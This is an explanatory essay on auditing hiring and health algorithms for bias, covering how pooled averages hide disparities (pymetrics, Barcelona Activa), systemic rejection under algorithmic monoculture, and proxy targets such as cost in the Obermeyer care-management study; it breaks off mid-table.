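In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The biased system gave police more leads, but its additional false matches disproportionately affected women, young people and members of ethnic minorities.

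## What disappears when results are averaged across jobs, stages or years?

A company that sells hiring software may screen people for hundreds of jobs. Combining the results into a single fairness figure can hide a harm, just as comparing one attribute at a time can. Suppose a tool screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs.

| Applicants who pass | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both jobs |
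|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Impact ratio of the less selected group | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The pooled impact ratio is 1.0, but Black applicants for the finance job pass at only 0.4 times the rate of white applicants. The arithmetic is the same as in the four-cell table of race and sex, with job in place of sex. White applicants for the warehouse job are also disadvantaged, but that does not help the Black applicants who failed the finance screening, and the finance job probably pays more.

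### Cancellation and Simpson's paradox

Let u_k be the share of Black applicants who apply for job k and v_k the share of white applicants who do. Let p_k and q_k be the pass rates of Black and white applicants for that job. The gap between the pooled rates is then

Σ u_k p_k − Σ v_k q_k = Σ u_k (p_k − q_k) + Σ (u_k − v_k) q_k

On the right, the sum containing (p_k − q_k) is the average gap within jobs. The sum containing (u_k − v_k) is the job-mix effect, which arises when the two groups apply for different jobs. In the table, the average gap within jobs is zero because the +30-point gap in one job cancels the −30-point gap in the other. The job-mix effect is zero because each group splits evenly between the jobs.

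The job mix can also hide a gap that disfavors the same group in every job. Suppose the tool passes 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 20% of white and 15% of Black applicants for the finance job. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 in both. If 80% of Black applicants but only 40% of white applicants apply for the warehouse job, then 39% of Black applicants and 36% of white applicants pass overall. Weighted by Black applicants' job choices, the gap within jobs averages −13 points, but the difference in job mix adds 16, so Black applicants have a higher overall pass rate despite a lower one in each job.

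In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Pooling can also suggest a gap that the separate decisions do not show, as in a well-known example from the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016). *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that the apparent bias against women vanished when analysts looked at each department separately, and that several departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

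*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that such a reversal cannot happen if both groups are spread across the categories in the same proportions. An auditor can therefore remove the effect by recalculating both groups' rates with the same job mix. If 60% of each group had applied for the warehouse job in the second example, 33% of Black applicants and 44% of white applicants would have passed, which restores the ratio of 0.75. This correction does not help with the first example, where the groups already have the same job mix and opposite gaps cancel.

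Averages can hide losses outside hiring too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines language models after training intended to reduce bias on a chosen attribute. The training did not appear to harm fairness on other attributes when results were averaged over all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts results became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### The pymetrics data

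Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured what pooling hides in data supplied by pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

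The software assesses applicants through 12 or 16 short online games rather than their CVs. The games are intended to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those who play more like the current employees, and recommends those who score above 0.5.

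On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues did not observe the employers' final decisions, but they treat the other applicants as rejected because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, more than hiring managers could read.

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) describes how it tried to prevent unequal results by adjusting every model to comply with federal guidelines and checking it again on real applicants, since the applicant pool can change the outcome. Its own researchers had also found no differences large enough to call for scrutiny, but had reported averages over many jobs.

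Bommasani and colleagues instead examined each position separately, as US guidelines direct. They counted adverse impact against a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. To check significance, they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is that of the group in question, s is the rate for the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a model recommends 55% of 200 white applicants and 40% of 20 Black applicants, for example, the impact ratio is 0.73 but z is only 1.3, so the position passes. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is 4.1 and the position fails.

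The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race and applied a standard correction for running many tests at once.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
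| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried for at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In the pooled data, the impact ratio is 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet 10.6% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in the positions with adverse impact, about 40,800 more applications would have passed the screening. Stanford HAI's press summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share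 of their applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

Stanford HAI illustrates the result with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. The actual pattern seems less symmetrical, since only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling probably hid mainly the large gaps in a minority of positions by averaging them with the small gaps in many others.

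Even averaging within occupations hid nearly all of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 16.7% of the 48 tested positions failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose average fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Those averages come from 8 and 10 positions, respectively.

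Comparing men with women found little adverse impact, affecting women in 1.75% of positions and men in 0.1%. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black men. Both exceed the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, perhaps partly because each subgroup was compared with the highest selection rate among a larger number of subgroups.

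New York City's audit rule allows employers to use pooled data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that an employer there can publish an audit with little or no data from its own hiring.

### How far the position-level results can be trusted

With 772 positions to test, some will fail by chance, and correcting for this lowers the share from 17.6% to 10.6%. The procedure also compares each group with the one that had the highest rate, which is partly due to luck. But both problems also affect the results for Hispanic applicants, and only 0.8% of positions failed for them. They submitted about 133,000 applications, not far below Black applicants' 155,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result for Black applicants.

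The share of applications affected is harder to interpret because the test is more likely to flag popular positions, where a large applicant pool makes a given gap easier to detect. The share also depends heavily on a few of these positions, since about 23% of the failing positions, or roughly 19, account for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants.

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them underestimate the total harm, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race and had to drop positions with too few reports. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, because employers that allowed pymetrics to ask about race may differ from those that did not.

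The applicants are also international. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London, so US racial categories and a US rule of thumb may not suit some positions.

The study does not test whether the games predict job performance. If they do, an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps. Otherwise, the models rejected people for no good reason. The gaps are real either way. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

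The researchers also have no evidence on what caused the gaps. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that her best guess is that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and Bana noted that someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The employees whose play the models learn from may also not be very diverse.

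The results suggest that building the four-fifths rule into a model's training does not guarantee equal treatment in use. Bommasani and colleagues report that outside researchers, in a study funded by pymetrics, inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them in this way. But a model that selects groups at similar rates in the training data may not do so among later applicants. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, also warn that tests based on selection rates become easier to game when developers optimise for them, and recommend combining them with other measures.

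The same data also showed systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected by every decision-maker they apply to. Comparisons of group rates do not measure this.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

Hiring usually has several stages, and small gaps can accumulate. If women advance at 90% of men's rate at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but women pass all three at only 73% of men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A later stage can also offset an earlier gap, so the final figures look equal.

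Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
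3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. Shortlisting rates looked different when Galdón-Clavell divided the entries.

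| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | about 0.77 |

Women did as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs and worse in other jobs. The ratio for women was 0.94 among candidates aged 16 to 25, 0.87 at 26 to 35 and 0.93 at 36 to 45, so the gap did not grow steadily with age.

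The effect of shortlisting also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors and rose in healthcare, where they were already a majority. It did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

The data also contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. No impact ratio could reveal their absence. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

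The audit can't show who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, and the vendor did not disclose how its ranking works. The data also don't include candidates' skills, experience or job-specific qualifications. As Galdón-Clavell notes, the software, the analysts and differences between candidates could all have contributed.

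The records have other gaps. The agency does not systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting, so the apparent equality in hiring may rest on incomplete data. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. This is possible only if the bands leave out entries with higher rates, so the salary results are also incomplete.

Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing firm Eticas.ai, recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers. Auditing firms could sell this service, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation but does not affect the arithmetic.

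### Five years in one average

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. A single figure for the whole period would describe neither year well. But overall shortlisting rates also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when the rates for both groups fall.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the 2017 figures imply rates of about 21% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 0.69. The 2022 figures imply about 9.7% and 8.4%, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69 while overall rates halved, the gap would still have fallen to about 3.3 points. Women's chances relative to men's did improve, but by less than the fall in the gap from 6.5 to 1.3 points suggests.

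The improvement also makes the other results harder to interpret. Galdón-Clavell does not give yearly ratios for salary, contract type and age, so the 0.786 in mid-salary jobs could reflect a problem that lasted throughout the period or one that had mostly disappeared by 2022.

Changes in who uses a service can also produce a trend. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) mentions an example from online comments, where a misleading pattern appeared only because people who joined early tended to write longer comments. The Barcelona trend could similarly reflect a change in the candidates or vacancies rather than in how analysts treated similar people.

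### The risks of dividing too finely

Auditors who divide data into enough pieces will find a gap somewhere by chance. If a system treats everyone equally and an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chance is unlikely to explain the ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs in Barcelona. Both have p-values below 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand tests. Galdón-Clavell gives no p-value for women aged 46 to 55, so that result is less certain.

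Striking figures for small groups can be weak evidence of a disparity. None of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates led to a referral to an employer, but even among Spanish candidates the referral rate was only 0.518%. At that rate, we would expect one or two referrals from 285 entries, so zero is not surprising. The low shortlisting rate for non-binary candidates, 3.51% against 11.89% for men, is much stronger evidence of a disparity.

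The choice of divisions also leaves room for manipulation. Gerchick and colleagues discuss "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that make a system look fair. A critic could instead search for the division that makes it look least fair. In Barcelona, the ratio is below 0.8 in the middle salary band and above 0.8 in the highest, but different boundaries might have changed which band had the low ratio.

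Deciding which differences an audit should adjust for is harder. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes conditional statistical parity, which compares groups after adjusting for "legitimate" factors, meaning those that ethics or law can justify. The process under audit can influence salary and sector, even though both may seem legitimate. In Barcelona, women's profiles were matched to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than men's, and women had lower averages in 15 of 20 sectors. Comparing women and men only within the same salary band would ignore any role the matching played in placing them there.

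Suppose an agency has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are strong candidates. Analysts shortlist 20% of strong candidates and 5% of the others, regardless of sex or salary. But they match all of the strong men and only half of the strong women to high-paid vacancies, and they match everyone else to mid-paid ones.

| Shortlisted | High-paid vacancies | Mid-paid vacancies | All vacancies |
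|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 500 (20%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Women | 50 of 250 (20%) | 75 of 750 (10%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |

The only unfair step was matching strong women to lower-paid jobs, which halved the number of women shortlisted for high-paid vacancies. Neither the overall rates nor the rates for high-paid vacancies show this. In the mid-paid column, men appear to face discrimination, with an impact ratio of 0.5, because the women in that pool include strong candidates who should have been in the high-paid pool. An auditor who could not see candidates' qualifications could not tell that the matching was unfair.

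Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time shortlisting because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. This makes preferences a less likely explanation but may not rule them out, since the profiles analysts use could reflect what candidates want. More importantly, because analysts do the matching, the type of vacancy a candidate is matched with is a result of the agency's own decisions.

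Adjusting for a factor is easier to defend when that factor was settled before the decision being audited. Berkeley's applicants chose a department before anyone judged their applications, so comparing men and women within departments is a reasonable check on admissions, though not on whatever steered women towards the more competitive departments. Pymetrics applicants also chose a position before a model scored them, so comparisons within positions are a firmer basis for judging the models than comparisons within salary bands are for judging the analysts in Barcelona.

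## What happens when the same people are rejected everywhere?

Checking each position separately can miss the harm of being rejected everywhere, because it does not follow people from one application to the next. Suppose ten people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects four of them.

| Number of people with | No rejections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers reject the same four people | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
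| Employers spread their rejections widely | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Each employer rejects 40% of applicants in both cases, and no employer could tell the cases apart from its own records. Four people suffer systemic rejection in the first case, while everyone gets at least one acceptance in the second. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a first acceptance is usually worth much more to a person than a second, a difference that average error rates don't capture.

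### From arbitrary decisions to monoculture

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an employer who makes arbitrary decisions, such as interviewing only people who wear purple shoelaces, usually wrongs nobody, because employers owe applicants no duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But when many employers use one algorithm that applies the same arbitrary rule, it can shut someone out of much of the job market without the justification that such exclusion requires. Machine-learning models can pick up arbitrary rules from quirks in their training data, and different vendors' models can pick up the same ones if they train on the same data. The algorithm could still satisfy the usual fairness metrics, since the people it misjudges need not share a protected attribute.

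In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to rules that do serve a purpose. They treat a screening algorithm as a bottleneck on opportunity. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. On their view, a severe bottleneck can deny equal opportunity even when each employer has a good reason to use it.

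Employers can also lose out when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, a state called algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse overall once competing firms share it.

In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left. A firm's own recruiters recognise the good applicant 40% of the time and otherwise rank all three at random, so they put her first 60% of the time. A vendor's algorithm identifies her 60% of the time and puts her first 73% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

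| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 44.0% | 39.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.7% | 43.3% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up at 43.3%, slightly worse off than if neither had. When the shared ranking puts the good applicant last, neither firm hires her, though a firm that evaluated applicants independently might have identified her.

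*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines losses to applicants rather than employers. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its measure divides the observed rate of such systemic failure by the rate expected if decisions were independent. In the first case above, the observed rate is 40% and the expected rate is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the ratio is 6.25.

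They then tested whether sharing components raises the ratio. Using credit and census records, they trained models for different tasks either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often. When they compared racial groups in the census data, they found little of this effect, with ratios near 1.

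Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects on how often systems failed the same people. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Knowing that two systems share a component is therefore not enough to predict how much their failures will overlap.

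### The independence baseline

To measure systemic rejection among people who each submit k applications, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Count the people who received no acceptances. Their share is the observed systemic rejection rate.
2. For each person, multiply together the rejection rates of the k positions to which he or she applied.
3. Average these products over everyone. This is the baseline.

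In symbols, the baseline is the average over applicants of

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

where s_j is the selection rate of the person's j-th position. Someone who applies to positions that select 70%, 60% and 40% of applicants has a baseline of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 7.2%. The product is one term of the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in independent trials with different chances.

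Toups and colleagues applied the same method to errors by commercial systems that classify text, speech and facial expressions. They had 11 datasets, each with results from three competing systems. On one set of spoken commands, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In every dataset, joint failures were more common than independent errors would produce.

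Improving one system did little to reduce the errors it shared with both rivals. These shared errors made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. In one example, an Amazon system became more accurate overall, but it corrected 78 shared errors and introduced 78 new ones.

### Systemic rejection in hiring

Bommasani and colleagues tested for systemic rejection in real hiring using pymetrics data, which link each person's applications to different employers. They found that 10% of people with four applications were rejected every time, compared with the roughly 3% (0.418⁴) expected if every position had the models' average rejection rate of 41.8% and decisions were independent.

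| Applications per person | People | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | about 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 522 | about 0.02% | 4% |

The expected rates here are approximate, because people who apply often may choose positions with unusual rejection rates. The researchers' baseline uses each position's rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. The 4% is only about 21 people, but none would be expected if rejections were independent.

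Some of the overlap arises because employers shared models. There were 42 models used by more than one employer, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. Few people did, so this explains little of the total. More often, different models scored the same game results, because Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any further application within 330 days. One bad session could therefore affect almost a year of applications.

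People might avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. To test this, the researchers drew a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score them with every applicable model, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. No one was rejected by every model, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%.

Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated a narrower search. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had already assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew applications at random. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

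That figure is an average, and some people would need many more applications. If the least successful person applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, the chance of being rejected by all 25 would be about 6%. Passing the screening gives an applicant only a chance of human attention, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

### Shared vendor or shared judgement of merit?

The independence baseline assumes that everyone who applies for a position has the same chance of passing. Real applicants differ in suitability, and this alone produces correlated rejections. Suppose half of all applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at each position, the other half have a 17% chance, and every employer decides separately. The average rejection rate is still about 42%, but 10% of people with four applications are rejected everywhere, the same share as in the pymetrics data.

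The same two groups would produce a rate of only about 1% at ten applications, so real applicants probably vary more than this, or those who apply ten times are unusual. Still, ordinary differences between people could explain much of the excess. The arithmetic would be the same if the first group were capable people who play the games in a way the models penalise, so rejection counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

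Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with data from the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team counted résumés as one applicant if they had the same name and the same values for characteristics such as race, sex and being over 40. Systemic rejection stayed close to the baseline. For example, among 318 such "applicants" with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with an expected 33.3%. The team suggests that excess systemic rejection may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

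The comparison does not support that conclusion well. Kline, Rose and Walters designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the characteristics under study, so employers had few differences in merit to agree on. Even employers with identical standards would have produced results near the baseline. The data show that independent outcomes are possible when applicants are about equally qualified, but not that real applicants would get them from separate employers.

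Evidence from medicine also suggests that human decisions can be strongly correlated. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsy results as the correct answers. The dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models' joint failures matched the baseline, which suggests that difficult cases caused much of the overlap.

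Difficulty did not explain all of the joint failures. The models' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Biopsies established the right answers, so these joint failures were definitely mistakes. The hiring data have no equivalent check, so a person every model rejected may or may not have been able to do the job.

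Another possible explanation is that people stop applying once they find work, leaving a pool of repeat applicants whom earlier screenings had rejected. This effect is probably small. For it alone to raise the expected 3% to 10%, more than half of those who received a recommendation would have had to stop applying, but the average position produced about 1,400 recommendations, far more than most employers could hire.

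Researchers could most directly separate a vendor's influence from merit by following people whom every model rejected into jobs they found elsewhere and measuring how well they performed. They could also have several vendors score the same people for similar jobs. If one vendor's models agreed with each other much more than with other vendors' models, the vendor's games or methods would be a likely cause. Agreement across vendors would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect either merit or a shared bias.

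The 330-day rule allows another test. Some people applied twice with the same game results, while others waited long enough to play the games again. If outcomes for similar positions matched much more often in the first group, part of the correlation would come from reusing one imperfect measurement. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call for natural experiments in which markets move towards or away from monoculture. An employer that changed vendors while its applicants stayed much the same would provide one.

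### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan dispute that monoculture excludes more people. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not employers share an algorithm. A person rejected by one firm can be the next firm's first choice, because the people already hired have left the pool. Using different algorithms would increase the total number of people hired only if employers created more jobs.

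Monoculture affects who goes without, but it doesn't necessarily make any one person's exclusion more likely. Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three applicants, A, B and C. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the applicants in six ways, and C comes last in two of them. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, C's chance of ending up jobless is one in three either way.

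This argument is strong for jobs but weaker for screening. The pymetrics study recorded recommendations, and the number of people who can get at least one isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screening is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. The argument also depends on scarcity. When a voice assistant recognizes one person's speech, that takes nothing away from anyone else, so errors shared across voice assistants do increase the number of people whom no product serves.

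Monoculture can also benefit applicants. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which firms that share a ranking make offers to the same people, so everyone who is hired gets a job at their preferred firm. Sending more applications also brings less advantage under monoculture, which may help people who cannot send many. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that monoculture can raise applicants' average welfare while lowering firms'.

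Sharing an algorithm need not hurt firms either. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than one ordinary shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate scores did best. Building one may be impractical, since someone would have to collect all the information that the separate firms use.

A remaining worry is that the same people could lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. But the pymetrics models judged people only on their games, so a new qualification could not change any of an applicant's scores within the 330-day period.

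## What if the system predicts the wrong thing?

The pymetrics models estimated how closely an applicant's play resembled that of current employees, not how well the applicant would do the job. Resemblance is a proxy target, a recorded quantity that a system predicts in place of what its users care about, often because the latter is hard to observe. A fairness metric calculated from the same record cannot show the difference, because it counts any prediction that matches the record as correct.

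*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives several examples of algorithms predicting the wrong thing. An admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School, trained on past admissions decisions, learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud, which depends on intent, but its algorithm predicted any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics including disability and age.

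### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats such cases as failures of measurement. Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they cannot observe directly, such as medical need or a teacher's effectiveness. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. The paper lists seven checks for construct validity and one for reliability.

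| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | A model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income, as a measure of socioeconomic status, ranks a chief executive above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that lead to no arrest |
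| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it should not? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model leaves out? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health |
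| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Low income goes with poor health, though wealthy students with low incomes are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The UK's Universal Credit system could count two monthly wages as one month's income and cut a claimant's benefits |

Measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that predict arrests, because all of them share the flaw of treating arrests as a measure of crime.

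### A score that predicts cost perfectly

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, E and F. It offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost for the coming year is at least $12,000. Members of group F find it harder to get appointments, so each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's cost for the year, compared with $3,000 in group E. The system predicts every patient's cost exactly.

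| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with two conditions | 500 (cost $6,000) | 200 (cost $4,000) |
| Patients with four conditions | 300 (cost $12,000) | 300 (cost $8,000) |
| Patients with six conditions | 200 (cost $18,000) | 500 (cost $12,000) |
| Patients offered extra care | 500 | 500 |

The score is perfectly calibrated to cost in both groups. The hospital selects half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The score also correctly identifies who will cost at least $12,000 and who won't, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. Yet patients with four conditions get extra care in group E but not in group F. If four conditions are enough to need the programme, the false negative rate is zero in group E and 37.5% in group F (300 of 800). An auditor with only the cost records could not discover this difference.

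### The care-management study

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this kind of harm in a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

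The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015.

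| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination may still have reduced the care Black patients received.

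Comparing selection rates would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm flagged them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. White patients would have had an impact ratio of 0.63, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Jacobs and Wallach cite the low share of Black patients among those flagged as a warning sign, but the share was low only relative to how sick Black patients were.

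To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated swaps between patients. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and exchanged them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally healthy. The swaps raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind that figure used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, and it only replaced white patients with Black ones, so the figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. A more realistic experiment trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target.

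| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
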